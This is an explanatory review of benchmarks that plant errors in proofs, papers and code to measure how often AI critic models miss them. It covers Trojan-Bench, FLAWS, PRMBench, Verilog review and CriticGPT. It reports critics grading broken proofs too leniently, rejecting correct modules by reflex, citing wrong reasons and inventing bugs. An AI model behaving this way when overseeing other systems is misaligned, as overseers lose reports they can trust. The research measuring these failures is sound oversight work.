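# How well reasoning-model critics catch plausible wrong steps

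## How errors are planted in sound solutions, and how many critics find

In research on how well AI models check reasoning, a critic is a language model that reads a solution it did not write and judges whether the solution is sound and, if not, where it first goes wrong. Many critics are reasoning models, meaning language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. To measure how often critics miss errors, researchers need solutions with known errors. They can collect flawed solutions and pay experts to mark the errors, which is slow, or they can plant errors in sound solutions. Whoever plants an error knows where it is and how much it affects the solution, and can choose what kind of error it is, which is impossible with naturally flawed solutions. But the resulting miss rate (the share of flawed solutions that a critic accepts) is reliable only if the errors are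 planted well.

### From a sound proof to a test item

The break can be very small. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, give an example built on a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem fixes positive integers $k$ and $d$ and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd $n$, all digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ exceed $d$. The reference proof writes the digit in position $i$, counting from zero at the right, as

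$$a_i = \left\lfloor \frac{n^{k-i} \bmod 2^{i+1}n}{2^i} \right\rfloor .$$

The numerator is a positive multiple of $n$, so it is at least $n$, and each digit exceeds $d$ once $n > 2^{k-1}(d+1)$. This argument covers positions 0 to $k-1$, so the proof must also note that $n^k$ is smaller than $(2n)^k$ and therefore has no digits further to the left. The broken version leaves this remark out. Every remaining line is true, and the omission loses one point of seven under the marking scheme.

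The source solution must be sound. Otherwise, as Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS*, which plants errors in machine-learning papers, a critic can report a mistake that was already there and be marked as having missed the planted one. They used only papers that had passed peer review at a major conference, which lowers the risk without removing it. The source should also be new to the critic, because a critic that saw the original in training could spot the change by comparison, without checking the reasoning. Training data can also reveal the labels. *PRMBench*, a set of broken solutions described further down, draws its problems from PRM800K, a public collection of solutions with a human label on each step, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves every model trained on PRM800K out of its comparison. The USAMO example has a higher risk of prior exposure than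 most, since its reference proof was public well before several of the models that graded it came out, and their scores are too high if memory helped them.

Researchers must also choose what kind of error to plant and where. A fixed list of error types makes results easy to compare, but a type on the list may not fit naturally into a given solution. Ospanov and colleagues used the marking scheme to choose where to plant errors. Xi and colleagues used the paper's main claims instead, which meant giving up control over the mix of error types.

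Edits meant to plant errors often turn out to be harmless. When Xi and colleagues first asked language models to plant errors, the models tended to produce superficial or stylistic slips, so the researchers had to rewrite the instructions to demand a core conceptual flaw. Human readers still found some edits that merely restated an assumption or spelled out a limitation the paper already had. A critic is right to pass over a harmless edit, but the benchmark counts this as a miss, which inflates the measured miss rate.

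The steps after the edit need attention too. If a planted error turns a 4 into a 5 and the next line goes on using 4, a critic can catch the clash without understanding any of the mathematics. Xi and colleagues allowed the planting model to change several passages for the sake of one error, so that the paper stayed coherent. When they looked at which errors their filters had thrown out, direct internal contradictions were one of the four usual reasons, along with algebraic trivialities, obviously infeasible methods and conflicts with well-known principles. Repairs can also go too far: smooth over every trace, and the text alone no longer gives the reader grounds to object. (Some designs add comments that defend the wrong step, which tests wording as much as mathematics.)

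Automation is most tempting, and probably least trustworthy, for confirming that an edit is really wrong. Xi and colleagues had a fresh instance of the model that planted each error check it. These checks rejected 17 of the 4,025 errors written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 of the 9,154 written by OpenAI's GPT 5, well under one percent of each. Human readers who looked at 59 errors from each model rejected six of Gemini's and two of GPT 5's. A checker that shares the planting model's misunderstandings will accept edits that aren't really errors. For code, researchers can run tests instead, but the check then depends on the tests being correct.

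Last, the critic gets the broken solution without being told about the break, though the instructions nearly always hint that there is an error. Xi and colleagues asked for the most serious errors in the paper, which presumes that there are some. Ospanov and colleagues tried three standard grading prompts on four models. One adds a warning about solutions that only "pretend" to be correct. With that prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded about 0.4 points out of seven lower than with the plainest prompt, and the other three models graded slightly higher. The prompts differ in other ways, so the warning may not have caused these differences, but a general call for suspicion evidently has little effect.

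### Trojan-Bench

The core of Trojan-Bench, the benchmark Ospanov and colleagues built on this procedure, is 48 proofs made by hand from the six USAMO 2025 problems. For each proof, they drew a random target grade from 0 to 7, picked the lines of the marking scheme that would have to fail to produce it, and damaged the matching parts of the reference proof. An error in a step that later steps depend on loses more marks than that step's own line carries. In Problem 6, for example, a wrong definition of the graph at the start means the proof can no longer justify applying its theorem to that graph.

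Their tally of error types has 77 entries: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors (such as a wrong construction or a misreading of the problem), 8 computational slips, 6 incomplete justifications, and 6 marked "none", presumably for proofs left intact. They chose logical gaps most often because these are the easiest to control.

Two experts graded all 48 proofs independently and then settled on a common grade for each. To express agreement the paper uses quadratic weighted kappa,

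$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49},$$

where $O_{ij}$ counts how often one grader gave $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the count to expect if the two graded independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Because the weights are squares, one disagreement of six points costs as much as 36 disagreements of one point. The two experts reached 0.76. They gave exactly the same grade to 58% of the proofs and came within a point of each other on 85%.

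Producing 48 proofs took months, so the authors also built TROJAN, a pipeline that generates more. A generator model (Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic) receives the problem, the reference proof, the marking scheme, one human-made example and a target score for each line of the scheme. It is instructed to match the size of the flaw to the number of points deducted. For a deduction of one point out of three, it should introduce an error such as an off-by-one index or an unchecked edge case. For two points, it should use an unproved hypothesis as if it had been proved, or get a case analysis wrong. For all three, it should omit the argument or invoke a theorem whose conditions aren't met.

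The same model then grades its own proof line by line under a separate prompt, compares the result with the target grade, and writes revision advice, such as making one error worse, softening another, or fixing a passage that reads like a patchwork. A third prompt makes the revisions. The loop stops when the proof passes the critique twice in a row, or after five rounds. These limits were chosen by having experts grade ten proofs at each of several settings. Agreement between the target and expert grades peaked at 0.88 with the chosen limits and was lower with seven or nine rounds, though ten proofs per setting are too few to show exactly how agreement varies with the limits.

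The pipeline produced 200 proofs from four competitions. Experts audited 50 and agreed with the intended grades at a kappa of 0.78, about as well as the two experts had agreed with each other on the handmade set. The self-checking loop therefore works reasonably well here, likely because the model has the reference proof and the marking scheme while it checks. But the generated proofs are an easier test than the handmade ones. On samples of 48 proofs from each set, all from USAMO 2025, models' agreement with the grades was 0.07 higher on average for the generated proofs.

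The authors put 20 models through the benchmark, leaving out the generator itself because models tend to favour their own work. In one setting the model sees the reference proof and the marking scheme, and in the other only the problem and the candidate proof. The table gives results for a selection on the handmade set, averaging 16 attempts per proof. Bias is the model's grade minus the human grade, so a positive number means leniency. (An appendix of the paper describes the signs the other way round, but the formula and the individual cases both fit this reading.)

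| Model | Kappa with reference | Kappa without | Bias with reference | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 0.55 | 0.40 | +1.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
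| GPT-5 Mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | +1.92 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | +2.92 | +1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.81 |

The best model scores were 0.69 with the reference solution and 0.53 without it, both below the experts' 0.76. With 48 proofs from six problems, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.76, as well as the order of the top few models. The gap between 0.53 and 0.76 is harder to attribute to chance, and it is the relevant one for most uses of a critic, where no reference solution is available. The newest graders date from the first half of 2026, so the table doesn't cover the strongest models from the end of that year.

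Nearly every model grades too generously when it has the reference. Without it, most grade too severely, and GPT-5's bias shifts by about a point and a half. A model can have a bias near zero and still grade inaccurately. Without the reference, GPT-5 Mini's score for a typical proof is off by 1.63 points, but its average bias is only 0.08 because its lenient and severe errors cancel out.

Weaker models grade better without the reference, and individual cases suggest why. Experts gave one broken proof for Problem 6 a 0. Without the reference, Kimi K2.5 listed six major faults, beginning with the construction of the graph, and gave the proof 0.69 on average. With the reference and the marking scheme, it called the construction viable and gave the same proof 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to surface matching. The marking scheme requires a graph, Hall's theorem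 (a condition for pairing off two groups) and a reduction to a smaller case, and the broken proof mentions all three. The problem is probably worse for planted errors than for natural ones, because a proof made by damaging the reference keeps its vocabulary and order, so a grader with a checklist finds every item on it.

Stronger models fail in a different way, by detecting the error but penalizing it too little. Gemini 3 Pro, grading another proof with a human grade of 0, deducted points for the wrong definition but gave full marks to the later steps that depend on it. On a proof of Problem 5 that deserved 5 points, it gave 7 in all 16 attempts. In one of those attempts, it identified the planted off-by-one error but treated it as a transcription slip. Counting such a case as a detection failure would be misleading, because the model found the error but misjudged its severity.

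Asking again does not help either, since the 16 attempts agreed with each other on 38 of the 48 proofs and a majority vote scored no better than a single try. The paper's own method, MABGrader, makes the model argue for each possible grade, then uses a bandit algorithm (a rule for dividing effort among competing options) to decide which defences to examine further. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 but needs the reference proof.

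Trojan-Bench measures how critics grade errors more than whether they find them. A critic that notices the missing remark in the base-$2n$ proof but thinks it too obvious to need stating will be scored as lenient, though some mathematicians would agree with the critic.

### FLAWS

FLAWS has critics locate the error instead of assigning a grade, and it extends the test from two-page proofs to whole papers. Xi and colleagues started from 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. A model lists a paper's main falsifiable claims, then, for each claim, plants one error that undermines it and explains the change in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each did this for all 623 papers, so that no result would depend only on errors planted by a single model.

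After the validity check described above, the researchers used two filters to remove easy errors. In the first, the planting model rejected any error it judged a reviewer model would find more than about a fifth of the time. GPT 5 rejected 81% of its own errors this way, and Gemini only 16%. The researchers then dropped errors whose supposed original text didn't match the paper closely enough, usually because the model had misquoted it. In the second filter, a fresh instance of the planting model was told that one of the claims in the altered source had been corrupted and searched for the error. The researchers discarded any error it found. They then picked one error per paper from those whose altered source still compiled, which left 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT 5, or 713 in all.

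The critics got the finished PDF and could return up to ten excerpts, ranked by seriousness. An error counts as found if any excerpt overlaps a passage that contains the error or one that the error makes wrong. This automatic scoring closely matched the judgments of two human annotators on 253 cases where they agreed.

| Critic | Found by first excerpt | Found within ten | Within ten, Gemini's errors | Within ten, GPT 5's errors |
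|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% | 23.4% | 13.6% |

Some of the spread comes from how many guesses each model makes. GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically return nine excerpts and Gemini returns four, with no penalty for wrong ones. Counting only the first excerpt, the five models find between 5% and 9% of the errors. On 115 errors planted in computer-science papers from outside machine learning, GPT 5 found 46% within ten excerpts and Gemini found 15%, so the difficulty isn't limited to one field.

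The results show no sign that models are especially bad at finding errors they planted themselves. GPT 5 does worse on its own errors than on Gemini's, and Gemini does better on its own than on GPT 5's, but all five critics do worse on GPT 5's errors. The fair comparison is therefore with the three models that planted nothing, which find between 1.35 and 1.6 times as many of Gemini's errors as of GPT 5's. GPT 5's ratio is 1.4, within that range. Gemini's is 1.7, which may reflect a slight advantage on its own errors or may be noise, since Gemini found only about 36 of GPT 5's.

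That is odd, because the last filter should have produced one. Every error in the benchmark is an error that its own planter had already looked for and missed. GPT 5 nevertheless found 31% of its own leftovers the second time round. The conditions had changed: it read a PDF instead of the source, and the scoring was a little more forgiving. Even so, a single failed search by a model seems to be weak evidence that its next search will fail. (This sits awkwardly beside Gemini 3 Pro's 16 near-identical gradings of Olympiad proofs, though giving a grade with the marking scheme in hand is a much narrower task than hunting through a paper, and those gradings ran at a low temperature, a setting that suppresses variation between attempts.)

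GPT 5's errors are harder for every critic to catch, and Xi and colleagues leave open whether GPT 5 writes subtler errors or only filters more strictly. Stricter filtering is at least plausible, since only 7% of GPT 5's errors survived the easy-error filters, compared with 39% of Gemini's.

The paper prints one of the surviving items in full. Its source paper studies rings of reviewers who bid on each other's submissions, and claims that such rings can win up to 30% of the papers they are after without detection. In the original, a positive bid doubles the score that matches a reviewer to a paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 instead. For a typical pair in one of the source paper's two datasets, this cuts the boost from roughly 0.26 to 0.1, which Gemini says is too little for the rings to do as well as the source paper claims. As a critic, Gemini returned four excerpts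 and missed the error. Grok 4 returned seven, and the sixth contained the formula, so Grok scored a hit.

It is debatable whether a critic should catch this error, because the new formula is sensible and only rerunning the simulation would prove that the 30% no longer follows. Grok's hit also calls for caution, because the scoring is designed to check only whether the critic picked the right excerpt, not whether its complaint about the excerpt is correct. FLAWS therefore measures localization, meaning whether the critic finds where the error is. Grounded detection, where the critic's stated reason for rejecting the work is the real error, can be no more common than localization.

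### PRMBench and its newer scores

An earlier benchmark, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), tests critics on individual steps of solutions to ordinary mathematics problems. It contains 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps, made by editing sound solutions to introduce errors from a list of categories. The categories fall under three headings: simplicity (redundant and circular steps), soundness (steps that are false or conflict with earlier ones) and sensitivity (including missing conditions and deceptive steps). Song and colleagues tested 25 models. These were mainly process reward models, which score each step of a solution and often write no reasoning, but they also included general models prompted to act as critics.

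The score is the plain average of two F1 values,

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,F1_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,F1_{\text{cor}},$$

one for picking out the wrong steps and one for picking out the correct ones. F1 is itself a compromise between flagging everything that deserves it and flagging nothing else. A critic that rejects every step gets zero for the second half, so it can't win by suspicion alone. In early 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, scored 68.8, and people scored 83.8.

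Reported scores have risen modestly since then. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 67.8, just below Gemini 2.0 Thinking. *GPRM* (2026) reports 72.9 for a four-billion-parameter critic trained for the task. Its table gives Gemini 2.0 Thinking 70.3 instead of 68.8, so the critic's lead is 2.6 or 4.1 points, depending on which score is used. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) raises a seven-billion-parameter process reward model from 65.5 to about 67 with further training. Before that training, the model scored 71.0 on soundness but only 52.1 on simplicity. A redundant step is a flaw but doesn't make the conclusion wrong, so some of the apparent missed errors under simplicity reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

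None of these comparisons includes a leading model of 2026. The closest results come from *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies the same score to clinical reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4, GPT-5.2 scored 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7, while two groups of open models averaged around 54. These results don't show how well the models would do in mathematics, but they make it unlikely that the test design had become trivial for strong models by the spring of 2026. The score counts correct steps as well as wrong ones to penalise critics that reject too much. A specialised medical reward model, for example, caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but scored 56.1 overall because it also rejected a great many sound ones.

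### What a detection rate on planted errors can and cannot show

When an error has been planted, we know what it is, so some conclusions are quite safe. If a model gives full marks sixteen times to a proof with a broken foundation, expert disagreement can't explain the failure. Rankings are also fairly safe, as long as every critic is tested on the same items and none of them helped choose those items. FLAWS, for example, fitted its ranking of five critics only to cases where the critic and the model that planted the error were different.

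The people who build the benchmark largely determine how high the detection rates are. In the last FLAWS filter, GPT 5 searched for the errors it had planted and found 53% of those that remained, while Gemini found 47% of its own. The filter removed the errors they found. If the researchers had kept them, the published rates would be much higher. If they had run the filter again, as they considered doing, the rates would be somewhat lower. GPT 5's 39% is the share it found among errors that a strong model had already missed once, so it doesn't show how many of the errors in next year's submissions GPT 5 would catch.

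A test that measures detection rates also needs a reasonable number of sound solutions from the same source. Otherwise, a critic that calls everything flawed would score very well. FLAWS gives its critics only altered papers and doesn't penalize false accusations. Trojan-Bench seems to have about six intact proofs, too few to estimate a false alarm rate (the share of correct solutions that a critic rejects). PRMBench does better because most of its solutions contain many correct steps, although testing a critic on correct steps in a flawed solution is not quite the same as testing it on a fully correct solution.

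The hardest question is whether planted errors are a good substitute for the errors that models make by themselves, and two results from Ospanov and colleagues suggest different answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to grade the proofs from their pipeline, then tested it on ProofBench, a collection of expert-graded proofs that models wrote without planted errors. Its kappa on ProofBench, with the reference provided, rose from 0.70 to 0.79, so the two kinds of error must have something in common. But before any such training, the larger Qwen3.5-27B had a kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench and only 0.36 on proofs with planted errors, both times with the reference and without extended thinking. That gap is very large, though planting can't explain all of it, because the two sets also differ in their problems and in their spread of grades, which affects kappa directly.

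## Whether planted errors are harder to catch than natural ones

A critic's miss rate depends on so much besides the origin of the errors that comparing figures from different benchmarks is close to useless. As a critic, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 2% of the buggy hardware modules in Mahmud's *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 20% of the flawed Olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), and 61% of the invalid university-level proofs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, by Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026). Nearly all the errors in these three sets are natural, meaning that a model made them while trying to solve the problem correctly. Since miss rates can range from 2% to 61% on natural errors alone, a miss rate of 30% on a planted set is no evidence that planting made the errors harder to catch.

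A fair comparison of planted and natural errors must use the same problems, because a difficult argument is hard to check whether its error is planted or natural. It must also match the solutions' length, or at least their number of errors. A solution with a planted error usually has only that one, while a natural failure may have several, and each gives the critic another chance to reject the solution. Pandit and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 marked only 44% of wrong steps as wrong but rejected 59% of flawed solutions, since marking one step is enough to reject a solution. The critic and its instructions must also stay the same, because any critic can miss fewer errors by rejecting more solutions, including correct ones.

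Few benchmarks meet these conditions, because most use only one source of errors. Song and colleagues edited correct solutions to make *PRMBench*, while Pandit and colleagues and Kong and colleagues collected model-written solutions and had experts mark them. A matched comparison needs both a correct solution to edit and a natural failure with a reliable label, for the same problem. In mathematics, that label takes a long time to produce. Pandit and colleagues' annotators needed 90 minutes on average to grade one solution, and reviewing the grade took another 63. With code, tests can supply the label, which is probably why the best matched evidence comes from code, even though it is quite different from Olympiad proofs.

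### A matched comparison in hardware code

Mahmud tested 12 models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each model saw a specification and one module, and had to judge whether the module met the specification without running anything. The main set has 114 designs, each with a correct module and a buggy one. In 97 designs, one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models produced the buggy module in a real failure, and in the other 17 an engineer wrote the fault by hand.

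Of the designs with a real model-written bug, 42 also have a version with a planted bug. To plant it, a program made one small change to the correct module, such as swapping an operator, flipping a comparison or exchanging the two outcomes of a conditional. For each design, the specification, the correct module and the critics are the same for both bugs. The buggy modules are only roughly the same length, because the model-written ones have their own structure, but both kinds average between 20 and 30 lines.

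The critics missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The table gives each critic's counts and its results on all 114 designs.

| Critic | Real bugs missed, of 42 | Planted bugs missed, of 42 | All bugs missed, of 114 | Correct modules rejected, of 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
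| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 3 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 30 | 47 |

Ten of the twelve critics missed more real bugs than planted ones. Llama, by far the weakest critic, accounts for a third of the missed real bugs, but the gap remains without it. The other eleven missed 19 of 462 real bugs and 5 of 462 planted ones. An unmatched comparison would have understated the gap, since across everything Mahmud collected, the critics missed 4.3% of bugs in the main set and 1.7% of planted ones.

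The direction of the result looks sound, but its size is less certain. The comparison rests on only 37 misses, and the 504 judgements on each side come from 12 critics judging the same 42 bugs, so a few awkward bugs could account for much of the difference. Mahmud reports p < 0.001 for the pooled counts, but that test treats every judgement as independent. After Mahmud corrected for testing twelve critics, the change in accuracy was not significant for any single critic.

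Mahmud suggests that a planted edit changes one visible token, while a model-written bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. The misses on planted bugs fit this explanation. Across all 50 planted bugs, the critics made ten misses, six of them on conditionals with swapped outcomes, which still read like ordinary code. The critics caught every swapped logical operator.

### Faulty labels and reflexive rejection

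Natural bugs have to be labeled, and the labels can be wrong. Mahmud counts a module as buggy if it fails its testbench, a script that runs the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the reference. After the critics had finished, an inspection of modules with only a few mismatches showed that six of the original 120 had logic equivalent to the reference. Three contained explicit time delays that made their outputs lag behind the test clock. The other three differed only in how the simulator treats the instant before anything has happened.

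These six modules had produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Most critics also appeared to miss between 30% and 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned generator, but this blind spot wasn't real, because all of those misses came from the three modules with delays. The figures above exclude all six modules, since including them would have made natural bugs look far harder to catch than they are. Mathematics has the same problem, since an expert can mark a terse but valid step as wrong, and nobody can run a proof in a simulator to check.

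The audit did not remove every doubtful label. All 12 critics rejected one module labeled correct, with good reason, because it does not match its specification for one combination of inputs.

False rejections were more common than missed bugs in these results, 325 to 59 across all critics. Individual critics rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules. When they wrongly rejected a module, they misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or objected to legal constructs. A critic that rejects by default will catch most planted and natural bugs, so it can show no gap between the two even if it can't tell buggy modules from correct ones. GPT-4.1 missed only one natural bug and one planted bug, but it rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules.

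Changing the answer format showed that much of that vigilance was indiscriminate rejection. By default, the critics had to give a verdict before a reason. Mahmud reversed the order and told them to trace the signals before deciding. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 59% to 19%, but its misses rose from 2% to 9%. GPT-4.1 mini's false rejections fell from 54% to 18%, while its misses rose from 3% to 14%. Gemma 4 improved without missing any more bugs. The comparison of real and planted bugs used only the verdict-first format, so the size of the gap for the two GPT-4.1 models when they reject less freely is unknown, and it could well be wider.

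Mahmud tested each change separately on these three models to find out which one mattered. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Keeping the verdict first but adding the instruction to trace the logic lowered accuracy by 1 point and tripled the length of the answers. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 13 points. Once a model has given a verdict, later reasoning rarely changes it, even when it should. Gemma 4 approved one module, then worked out that it computed XOR where the specification asked for XNOR, but did not change its verdict. The default format produced 15 such contradictions, and the reversed format resolved all of them correctly.

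Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only model Mahmud ran both with and without extended thinking, and the setting made almost no difference. Haiku missed three bugs with extended thinking and four without, and rejected two correct modules either way. But this is a weak test of reasoning, because Haiku seems to have reasoned about as much in both settings, just in a different part of its output. Its typical answer was 555 tokens with extended thinking and 477 without.

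Voting didn't improve accuracy. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models and took each model's majority answer, but accuracy stayed level or fell by up to 1.3 points. The five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of modules, so a vote could rarely change the result. A majority vote across three models from different companies reached 97.4%, the same as the best single model.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

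A critic can also reject a buggy module because of something that isn't a bug. Mahmud had two models judge the reason given for each of the 1,309 correct rejections in the main set, with a third model to break ties. The critic named the real defect in 94% of these rejections, and the strongest critics almost always did. Llama 3.3 rejected 84 of the 114 buggy modules but named the real defect in only 47.

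When only the verdict is scored, a critic can get credit for catching a bug it didn't find. In one module, the reset worked independently of the clock, although the specification required everything to follow the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both got credit for rejecting the module, but they cited a legal piece of syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the syntax but overlooked the reset, which was its only miss in the main set.

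If only grounded rejections count as detections, the pooled miss rate on the main set rises from 4.3% to 9.8%. Each judging model rated explanations from its own family more favourably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by up to 9 points. A person checked the 50 explanations that the panel had labelled as false claims and confirmed 48 of the labels. Mahmud did not audit any explanations for the planted bugs, so the gap in grounded detection between planted and natural errors is unknown.

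### When people plant the bugs

An older OpenAI study seems to point the other way. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler.

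The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. Other contractors then reviewed code from both sets, typically spending about fifty minutes on each item. Their reviews were more often complete for the natural bugs, even though the planted bugs were more severe on average. The planted bugs were therefore harder for people to catch, which is the opposite of the result for critics on hardware code.

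The two results are compatible because the bugs in each set were selected in opposite ways. Every natural bug in OpenAI's set had already been caught by a person, while the planted ones had to get past a critic. Natural bugs that nobody noticed could not enter the set, and there were probably many of them. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When reviewers were shown the answers in which it reported a problem, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. A second rater working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and most of these tasks weren't code. Still, the first rater had evidently missed many natural errors.

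How well the critics did on each set is harder to determine, because McAleese and colleagues graph the catch rates without printing the values and used a different measure for each set. For planted bugs, they mainly checked whether a critique named the known bug, and for natural bugs, whether it left out any severe problem. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural bugs. These preferences are not detection rates, but they suggest that the models' lead over people was smaller on natural bugs.

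Training may be part of the reason. CriticGPT learned mostly from planted bugs, and before the team added a search step, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. But critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds, perhaps because raters agree less about which critique is better when they have no known bug to check against.

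The critics also invented bugs far more often than people did. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer still, but more than contractors working alone. The models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length. They didn't know which balance would be best for training, and they describe the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks as still quite high.

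The team's least successful experiment used natural errors that were hard to see. For each difficult programming-contest problem, the team sampled solutions until it had one that passed the tests and one that failed, then asked contractors to pick the working one. Critiques gave no significant help because the critic couldn't spot the bugs. The critic was an early one, but the result shows that natural errors can be very hard to catch when nobody has filtered out the difficult ones.

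### Matching the kind of error is not enough

One remedy is to plant errors that look more like natural ones. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, altered numbers in GPT-4's solutions to school word problems, then checked whether GPT-4 makes such errors unprompted. Among 74 naturally flawed solutions, seven contained a calculation error that carried through into later steps, like the planted ones, and six more tried to skip intermediate steps. Yee and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that their planted errors are realistic, and it does show that such errors occur naturally. But the other 61 solutions, more than four fifths, fit neither description, so a critic's results on altered numbers would be weak evidence of how well it catches most of GPT-4's natural errors.

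A later experiment reproduced the natural errors almost exactly, and the gap remained. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice their own mistakes by training them on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. A fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a fixed phrase admitting the mistake and then the correct step.

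In one test, researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and let the trained model continue. The planted errors came from the program that had made the training errors. The natural errors came from a twin model trained only on correct solutions, as a stand-in for the trained model's own errors. On Sudoku, the version built on Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma 3 version recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. The Qwen2.5 version recognised 100% and 78%, but the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%.

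The planted errors in multiplication were fairly realistic. For each of 100 flawed solutions per model, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 errors from their program and looked for the exact wrong step the model had written. They found it in 95% to 99% of cases. They didn't run this check on Sudoku, where the sharpest drop occurred, so unrealistic planted errors might explain some of that drop. They can't easily explain Gemma's result on multiplication, where the program reproduced 99% of the natural errors.

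Planted and natural errors fall in different places. The program can put a wrong digit into a step that the model would have got right, so the model has a correct value to compare it with. A natural error falls where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and recalculating is likely to give the same wrong value. One result supports this explanation. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it wrote the same error again a quarter of the time.

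These were tiny models continuing solutions, and a separate critic may not share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the solution. Pandit and colleagues found little sign that larger models are worse at catching their own errors. GPT-5 identified 79% of the wrong steps in its own solutions, 74% of those in Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 81% of those in Claude Sonnet 4's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 did worst on Gemini's errors, so those errors were probably just harder to spot.

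### Natural errors in mathematics

*Hard2Verify* is still a useful reference on natural errors in competition mathematics, even though the critic models it tests date from 2025. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent Olympiad-level problems. Experts marked each of the 1,860 steps in the resulting 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this strict standard, 158 of the 200 solutions were flawed.

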